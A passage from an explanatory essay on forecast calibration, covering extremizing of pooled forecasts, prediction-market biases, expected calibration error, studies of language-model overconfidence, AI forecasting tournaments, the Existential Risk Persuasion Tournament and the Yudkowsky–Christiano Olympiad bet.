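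Whoever applies the rule picks the value of a or T that would have scored best on resolved questions. The rule never changes the order of the forecasts, so it can't add resolution. It also can't change a forecast of 100%, because the log-odds are infinite and stay infinite after any division. And it fails to correct a forecaster whose probabilities are too high at every level, because it always leaves 50% at 50%. Platt scaling, a common extension, adds a constant to the log-odds as well as multiplying them.

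### Why averages are underconfident

Suppose two people start at 50%, and each then finds an independent piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had seen both pieces would multiply the odds, 7 to 3 for each, and get 49 to 9, or 84%. Each person was right to be cautious given what she knew, but averaging their probabilities doesn't combine their separate evidence. Extremizing with a = 2 gives exactly the right answer. With five such people, the right answer would be 98.6%, and a would have to be 5.

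Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave this explanation in 2014, along with a second one about the ends of the scale. If the right answer is 95%, one person might say 80% and another 99%. Those errors are about equal in log-odds, so averaging the log-odds gives about 95%, but the plain average is just under 90%. There is more room for error towards 50% than towards 100%, so random errors pull the plain average towards 50%. Averaging the log-odds avoids this second problem but not the first. Ville Satopää and colleagues later built the first explanation into a statistical model in which each forecaster sees only part of the evidence. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) lists fine-tuned pooling formulas as one of four reasons the Good Judgment Project beat the simple average of the crowd.

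The argument depends on people knowing different things. If both of them had read the same newspaper article, 70% would be the right answer and 84% would be overconfident. The online textbook chapter *Better forecasting* explains that there would then be no sharing of information left to simulate. Forecasts from a team that has already discussed the question should need less extremizing than forecasts from strangers, and those from a crowd of overconfident people may need none.

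Extremizing can also push in the wrong direction. Say the base rate is 10% and two people with independent evidence each arrive at 30%. Their combined evidence justifies 62%, but extremizing with a = 2 gives 16%, because the rule moves probabilities away from 50% regardless of the base rate. Moving them away from the base rate instead fixes this, but then someone has to decide what the base rate is.

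Shared information limits the benefit of pooling several language models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so averaging the three removes only about 15% of the variance of a single model's errors, compared with two-thirds if the errors were independent. Some correlation is expected between any two sensible forecasters, because a surprising outcome counts as an error for both. Still, an average of such models probably deserves little extremizing. All three models also gave probabilities that were 7 to 14 points too high on average, a bias better corrected with Platt's constant than with a multiplier.

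### Market prices

A prediction market pools beliefs through trading. A contract pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents can be read as a probability of 70%. The best-known flaw in such prices is the favorite–longshot bias, in which long shots are overpriced and favorites underpriced. The psychologist Richard Griffith first documented it in 1949, in bets on horse races. Prices with this bias are underconfident, and mild extremizing would correct them. With a = 1.2, for example, a price of 5 cents becomes a probability of 3% and a price of 95 cents becomes 97%.

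A person who keeps paying 5 cents for a 3% chance of a dollar loses 40% of the money she bets, even though the price is only two points too high. Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan found this pattern in 2025 on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, where cheap contracts won less often than their prices implied. Prices for near-certain contracts may be too low partly for reasons unrelated to traders' beliefs, since few traders will tie up 97 cents for months to earn three.

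Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) gives an example of forecasts near 100%. Before the Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, markets put the chance of a rate cut in the low 90s, while superforecasters put it at 100%. The Fed did cut rates. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, treats this as a win over the market, but one cut is hardly evidence against a forecast of 92%. Checking the company's broader claim that its forecasters consistently beat the market on Fed decisions would require the full record.

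Even with this bias, market prices are hard to improve on. ForecastBench, an ongoing competition that scores AI systems and people on the same questions, takes some questions from Polymarket and other forecasting sites and shows forecasters the current market price. According to *The copier line*, an analysis of its scores, 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than they would have by copying the price, and none demonstrably beat it.

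### Expected calibration error

Machine learning researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort a model's answers into groups, called bins, by stated confidence. If bin k holds n_k of the N answers, with average confidence p_k and a share s_k of right answers, then

ECE = (1/N) Σ n_k |p_k − s_k|

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the miscalibration term from the Brier score with absolute gaps instead of squared ones. Kolassa's 64 forecasts have an ECE of 0.078, so the stated probabilities were off by about 8 percentage points on average.

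ECE depends on the choice of bins because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 82% confidence and gets 36 right, then gives 50 at 88% and gets 49 right. It is ten points overconfident on the first set and ten points underconfident on the second. With a single bin from 80% to 90%, average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the ECE is zero. With the bin split at 85%, the ECE is ten points. Very narrow bins can make ECE too high, because each holds so few answers that chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. Like the miscalibration term, ECE isn't a proper scoring rule, and a model can get an ECE of zero by stating its average accuracy for every answer.

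ECE became popular through a 2017 paper by Chuan Guo and colleagues. They found that the deep image classifiers of the time were badly overconfident, unlike the smaller networks of earlier years, and that temperature scaling, which fits a single number, fixed most of the problem. Their finding doesn't hold for neural networks in general, though it is often quoted as if it did. By 2021, Matthias Minderer and colleagues had found that some of the newest and most accurate image classifiers were also among the best calibrated. In language models, calibration depends a good deal on the stage of training.

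### How sure a language model is

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. When the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read off the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. But companies often keep these probabilities private, and they are of little use when the answer is a long paragraph. A researcher can instead ask the model how confident it is. The model then writes a number as it would write any other text, and this number may not match the token probabilities.

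Language models first learn to predict text, and at that stage their token probabilities are usually well calibrated. Developers then train them further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after this post-training on a standard test of factual knowledge. In normal chat use, average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, but the average ECE of the token probabilities rose from 6 points to 22. Most of the increase in ECE came from the post-training itself, and a little came from the chat format. One suggested cause is that the automated graders used in post-training give higher scores to confident answers, whether right or wrong.

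In the same study, researchers showed each model a question with a proposed answer, sometimes as the model's own reply and sometimes as the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Models that gave a percentage were on average 18 points more confident when the same answer appeared as their own. Presenting a model's answer as though the user had written it is therefore an easy way to get a better-calibrated number.

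Researchers haven't settled which method of reading confidence is better. Katherine Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that, after post-training, stated numbers were better calibrated than token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the reverse in most of their comparisons. In the larger of two Llama models, the ECE was 11 points when they read the probability of the token "true" and 41 points when the model wrote a percentage. But they asked about every option, including the wrong ones, which is a harsher test than asking a model only about the answer it chose.

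ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested the stated confidence of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished questions with four options each. Some questions were solvable, such as a calculation with many steps. Others were nearly hopeless, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guesses at random and says 25% every time can expect a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

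The paper treats these scores as a measure of calibration, but a Brier score also improves when more answers are right. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, almost level with the best models, though the volunteer got 70.5% of the answers right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7%. If each had stated their overall accuracy as their confidence in every answer, the volunteer would have scored 0.208 and Gemini 0.143. Varying confidence from question to question improved the volunteer's score by 0.103 and Gemini's by 0.040. One volunteer is a tiny sample, but on these questions the human seems to have been much better than Gemini at telling which of their own answers were right.

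Models are also overconfident about future events, whose outcomes they can't have memorized. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models 300 Kalshi questions that closed after their training data ended. Their average confidence ranged from 74% to 82%, but they were right 64% to 69% of the time.

The gap was far larger when a model had to predict its own success at research. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, and state a probability for each. The model then spent about three weeks on them. After the researchers removed 13 problems that were already solved or badly posed, 87 remained. The model had given itself a 62% chance on average, but it solved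 only nine, or about 10%.

Its Brier score was 0.351, and about 0.27 of that was the miscalibration term. A forecast of 10% for every problem would have scored 0.093. The probabilities still contained useful information, because a solved problem had a higher one than an unsolved problem about 71% of the time. Temperature scaling couldn't have rescued them, however. Every forecast was at least 50%, and no temperature moves a forecast from above 50% to below it. A constant works much better. Subtracting 2.6 from the log-odds, which divides the odds by 14, gives the last column of this table:

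| Stated probability | Problems | Solved | Average stated | After dividing the odds by 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 (5%) | 53% | 7% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 (5%) | 62% | 10% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 (18%) | 72% | 16% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 (38%) | 83% | 25% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 90% | 39% |

The fit is good partly because the constant comes from the same 87 problems, and a different field or a newer model might need a different constant. The gap may also be wider because the model kept only problems with high estimates, which tends to select those where the estimate was too high.

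### AI forecasters

People who build forecasting bots routinely recalibrate their forecasts. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most of the winning bots in its tournaments average several forecasts, adjust the result for calibration, and limit how close it can get to 0% or 100%. Recalibration can change which forecaster scores better. A review titled *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a test on 177 past Metaculus questions in which a language model scored 0.0999 and the human crowd 0.0952 (lower is better). Platt scaling improved the model's score to 0.0934, ahead of the crowd's, but nobody applied the same correction to the crowd.

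The best AI systems now forecast about as accurately as the best humans on standard questions, but this doesn't show which side is better calibrated, because accuracy also depends on resolution. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that it admits gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are much of what makes them good. The institute planned a new human round for fall 2026, but no results seem to have come out by early December. Metaculus avoids the need to extrapolate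 by having people and bots forecast in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that its team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). A year earlier the gap had been 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot in the individual rankings.

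## What a track record says about forecasts of AI

Tournaments score all their forecasters, but members of the rationalist community, which grew up around the website LessWrong from 2009, took up calibration as a personal discipline. The community's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, works on the risks of advanced AI, and its early members read widely in the psychology of overconfidence. They reasoned that someone who assigns a probability of 80% to each of fifty predictions will find out whether about 80% of them come true.

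Members write down a prediction with a probability and a date, record the outcome, and look at their calibration curve once they have enough predictions. Websites such as PredictionBook and Fatebook keep track of the predictions and outcomes. The blogger Scott Alexander published a list of predictions most years from 2014 and graded it publicly. The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, made a quiz game that scores players on their stated confidence. Many members also bet small sums against each other.

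### When to trust yourself over the experts

Someone with a good record on everyday predictions still has to decide what to do when they disagree with the experts. Yudkowsky discusses this question in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He uses "modest epistemology" for the view that people should defer to experts or peers and distrust their own reasons for being an exception, since every crank has such reasons too.

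He suspects this view appeals to people largely for emotional reasons. Some people avoid anything they might fail at, which he calls anxious underconfidence. Someone he knew, for example, liked physics but set out to become a nurse because success was certain. Others resent anyone who aims above their station. Both feelings make it seem safe to claim too little, but saying 60% when the evidence warrants 90% is as much an error as the reverse. People who have been warned about overconfidence can make this error by overcorrecting.

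In the chapter *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky recommends judging case by case. He asks whether the people in a field have any incentive to find the right answer, then checks his own results against theirs. He expects most people to improve on their civilization's knowledge at most twice in a lifetime. He says it is much easier to pick the better side in an existing dispute between experts, and that he did this when he sided with the economist Scott Sumner against the Bank of Japan. He advises readers to bet real money on everything.

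Yudkowsky lost one of his own bets. He staked $25 at even odds that physicists would not find the Higgs boson, after experiments had ruled out 90% of the masses it might have. If the particle had been 90% likely to exist beforehand, those failed searches would have lowered the probability to 47%, so the bet was about fair for someone with that much trust in the theory and attractive to anyone with less. Physicists then found the particle in the remaining 10% of the range. Yudkowsky concluded that they were better at this than he had thought, and he recommends changing your estimate a lot after a single result when you have no others. But one result provides limited evidence. Someone who started at 99% would have been at 91% just before the discovery, so the discovery only about doubles the odds of the 99% view against the 90% one.

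Gregory Lewis, a doctor who was then researching biological risks, defends a strong form of modesty in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees, have shared all their evidence, and still disagree. Adam thinks there is an 80% chance that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice thinks there is a 40% chance. A bystander who knew only this would say 60%. Lewis argues that Adam should say 60% too, because the fact that one of the opinions is his own is no evidence that it is right. Lewis also argues that Adam's opinion should count for almost nothing against that of a field of experts. To favor his own view over theirs, Adam would have to show that he is better than they are, all things considered, and not just that they are biased.

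Lewis still wants people to think for themselves. He suggests keeping two probabilities, one from your own reading of the evidence and one that takes account of what others believe. He recommends believing the second, but the first is usually more useful to share, because anyone who pools opinions that already take account of each other will count the same evidence twice.

The argument is strong when the peers share their evidence. When they don't, splitting the difference gives a probability that is too cautious, as with the two people at 70% whose combined evidence justified 84%. Lewis also concedes that choosing the right experts can take so much judgment that it starts to resemble the reasoning he wants to avoid. Few philosophers accept modesty as strong as his, so a consistently modest person would have to defer to them and reject it. He exempts modesty itself to avoid this, which he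 admits is inelegant.

A reader's long comment under *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, the book's last chapter, raises the objection that most needs an answer. Yudkowsky explains why experts might overlook a good idea, but what a person sees is an idea that looks good. Whether to back it depends on how often good-looking ideas turn out to be good, and the book never says.­­­­

A calibration record could supply that number. Suppose a contrarian logs 20 claims to which the experts give a 5% chance, and four turn out to be true. If he had said 80% each time, his Brier score would be 0.52, against 0.18 for the experts. If he had said 20%, it would be 0.16, slightly better than theirs. The experts were too sure that the claims were false, but the contrarian was still wrong to believe them. Lewis calls the best contrarians epistemic venture capitalists, because he thinks they are right more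 often than chance but still usually wrong.

Yudkowsky writes that he would take modesty seriously if he saw its advocates outperform other people, and Lewis asks for a clear track record, but neither produced one. In the comments on Lewis's essay, a defender called the record of Yudkowsky and his circle really strong, while Lewis saw one big win, on AI, and little else. Many of the disputed questions, such as free will, may never be settled.

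Good data, where they exist, support a middle position. Most forecasters on ForecastBench would have done better by copying the market price, and Yudkowsky himself defers to the market on short-term stock prices. But superforecasters beat most other people year after year. A review of the book, also titled *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), notes that Yudkowsky treats general statistics and detailed theories as competing approaches, whereas Tetlock advises forecasters to combine them.

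### Grading old predictions

People who forecast the distant future rarely leave a record that anyone can score. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy reviewed past forecasting exercises in *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019). Most of the forecasts were too vague to judge, few came with probabilities, and the facts needed to check them were often hard to find. There was usually no simple method to compare them with, so nobody could tell whether the questions had been hard. He concluded that people can learn little from these exercises about how well anyone can forecast decades ahead.

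In 2022, the consultancy Arb Research collected several hundred predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and judged a little under half of the clear ones correct. Holden Karnofsky, who had commissioned the work, thought this was a fine result for such difficult questions. The programmer Dan Luu thought the grading was far too generous. In his own review of well-known futurists that year, he judged 7% of Ray Kurzweil's predictions correct, 3% of Michio Kaku's and 10% of Patrick Dixon's, and found several other futurists' predictions too vague to score.

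A forecaster's measured accuracy can depend heavily on the grader, as Kurzweil's case shows. He judged 86% of his own predictions for 2009 correct or essentially correct. Volunteers organized by the researcher Stuart Armstrong gave a figure below half for predictions from one of Kurzweil's books. The graders used different sets of predictions, which makes their figures harder to compare.

Vague wording alone can produce a spread like that. Suppose that of 100 predictions, 20 are clearly right, 30 are clearly wrong and 50 could be read either way. The score is 70% if the grader counts the unclear ones as right, 20% if they count as wrong, and 40% if they are left out. Adding easy predictions raises all three scores. None of these scores measures calibration, because a writer who is right 45% of the time is overconfident if he meant "almost certainly" and underconfident if he meant "just possibly".

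### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoided most of these problems. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts gave numerical forecasts on questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They worked in teams and could win prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability each group had given to four AI results that came about:

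| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

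Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, where the experts did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The climate and AI experts were different people, but perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and AI did progress fast.

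Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. This is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it seems, because many questions were about unlikely events that, as expected, didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

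The four results in the table are closer to one surprise about AI than to four separate failures, because the same advances in language models lie behind all of them. Kadane and Lichtenstein raised this problem about questions with a common cause. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' numbers would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If the results were as strongly linked as possible, the chance would be 2.3%, the same as for the Olympiad result alone. A calibrated forecaster will see 2.3% events happen now and then, so the table doesn't by itself show that superforecasters are badly calibrated.

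That one surprise is still some evidence. If we treat each group as a single forecaster, the results favor the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1 if the four results were independent, but by less than 4 to 1 if they were as closely linked as possible. The true ratio is probably much closer to 4 to 1.

People who expect very fast progress have also made mistakes. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI development. Early the next year, the project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The project was grading its own work, and a scenario has no probabilities to calibrate, but it overestimated progress, which is the opposite of the tournament's error.

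### From benchmarks to extinction

The tournament also asked about the rest of the century. Rose Hadshar and the institute give these median estimates for 2100, where a catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within five years and extinction means fewer than 5,000 survivors:

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

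The correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. The institute therefore could not use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run estimates to believe, as it had hoped to do. With only 38 questions, many of them easy, the accuracy scores may be too crude to reveal a modest link, but there is no sign of a strong one.

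Even if we ignore this and weight the two groups by their record on AI, the average always falls between their estimates, and we can't tell from the record whether both estimates are far too low or far too high. With equal weights, the average probability of extinction from AI is 1.7%. Weighting the experts nearly 4 to 1 raises it to 2.4%, and 65 to 1 raises it to 3%.

Checking the calibration of such small probabilities directly would take a great many independent questions, and nobody has even 100 about extinction. If someone gives a 3% chance to each of 100 independent events, there is about a 5% chance that none of them happens even if 3% is exactly right.

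Estimates of small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) pointed to a survey of the public in which asking for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An institute employee replied that the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or had thought about the subject before. But even a tenfold effect would exceed the roughly eightfold gap between the two groups' estimates of extinction from AI.

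The choice of participants also matters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some forecasters with strong records are also more worried than the tournament's superforecasters. According to a comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, one such group, Samotsvety, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. A takeover need not mean extinction, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

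Four months of argument hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views, and did so more freely where no result would show they were wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run. Their views are hard to test because they agree with everybody else on most questions that will resolve soon.

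For questions beyond 2030, the organizers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. This may not favor the superforecasters, because their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts.

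The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the odds shift ninefold towards the experts, but if he doesn't, they shift towards the superforecasters by only about 9%.

### The Olympiad bet

The same arithmetic applies to the best-known bet about AI progress. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2021 about how suddenly AI would advance, and looked for a nearer event they disagreed about. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). The question was whether, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to win gold. Christiano gave this a probability of 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it at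 least 16%. Because Yudkowsky didn't go higher, Christiano took his figure to be 16%.

Christiano had also mentioned 4%, first as a quick guess and later for an AI solving the hardest problem. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he said he had moved to 8% for gold after looking at real problems and medal cutoffs. Mistakenly using 4% as his forecast for gold would double Yudkowsky's credit.

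AI systems reached gold level in July 2025, and the market resolved to yes with Christiano's agreement. To see what this is worth, take the odds that Yudkowsky is the better guide and multiply them by the ratio of the probabilities that the two men gave to the outcome:

new odds = old odds × (0.16 / 0.08) = old odds × 2

Someone who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally should now favor Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. Someone who had favored Christiano by 4 to 1 should still favor him by 2 to 1. If no AI had won gold, the ratio of their probabilities would have been 0.84/0.92, shifting the odds towards Christiano by about 10%. The result is almost no evidence of how well calibrated either man is, since both thought gold was unlikely.

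Christiano called the doubling one bit of credit and warned that such updates are slow. They are even slower after counting the bets Yudkowsky would lose. If Yudkowsky's 16% were exactly right every time, he would gain one bit in 16% of such bets and lose 0.13 bits in the rest, for an average gain of 0.05 bits per bet. At that rate, he would need more than 130 independent bets to reach odds of 100 to 1.

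Even a factor of two may be too large a shift in the odds. Christiano accepted that neither of them had thought carefully about the Olympiad, and that a few hours' guesswork is an imperfect test of the theories behind it. One commenter would have shifted the odds by only about 5%. Christiano expected the result to matter more for his view of AI, and said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

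Yudkowsky's wider record is harder to score. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that people gave too much weight to Yudkowsky's very high estimates of the danger from AI. Garfinkel listed dramatic predictions that had failed. Around 1999, Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology would probably wipe out humanity by 2010. In 2001, he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

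Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he was about twenty when he made the forecasts, had since publicly renounced those views, and had taken the risks of AI seriously years before most experts did. Garfinkel had said that he was picking out poor predictions and that a full survey would show a better record, so his list can't be used to estimate how often Yudkowsky is right. It is better evidence that Yudkowsky once tended to make confident, dramatic forecasts about technology. How much that matters now depends on whether he still reasons the same way.

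More bets would help, but the two men struggled to find any. Yudkowsky named several developments that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but he pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world ended.
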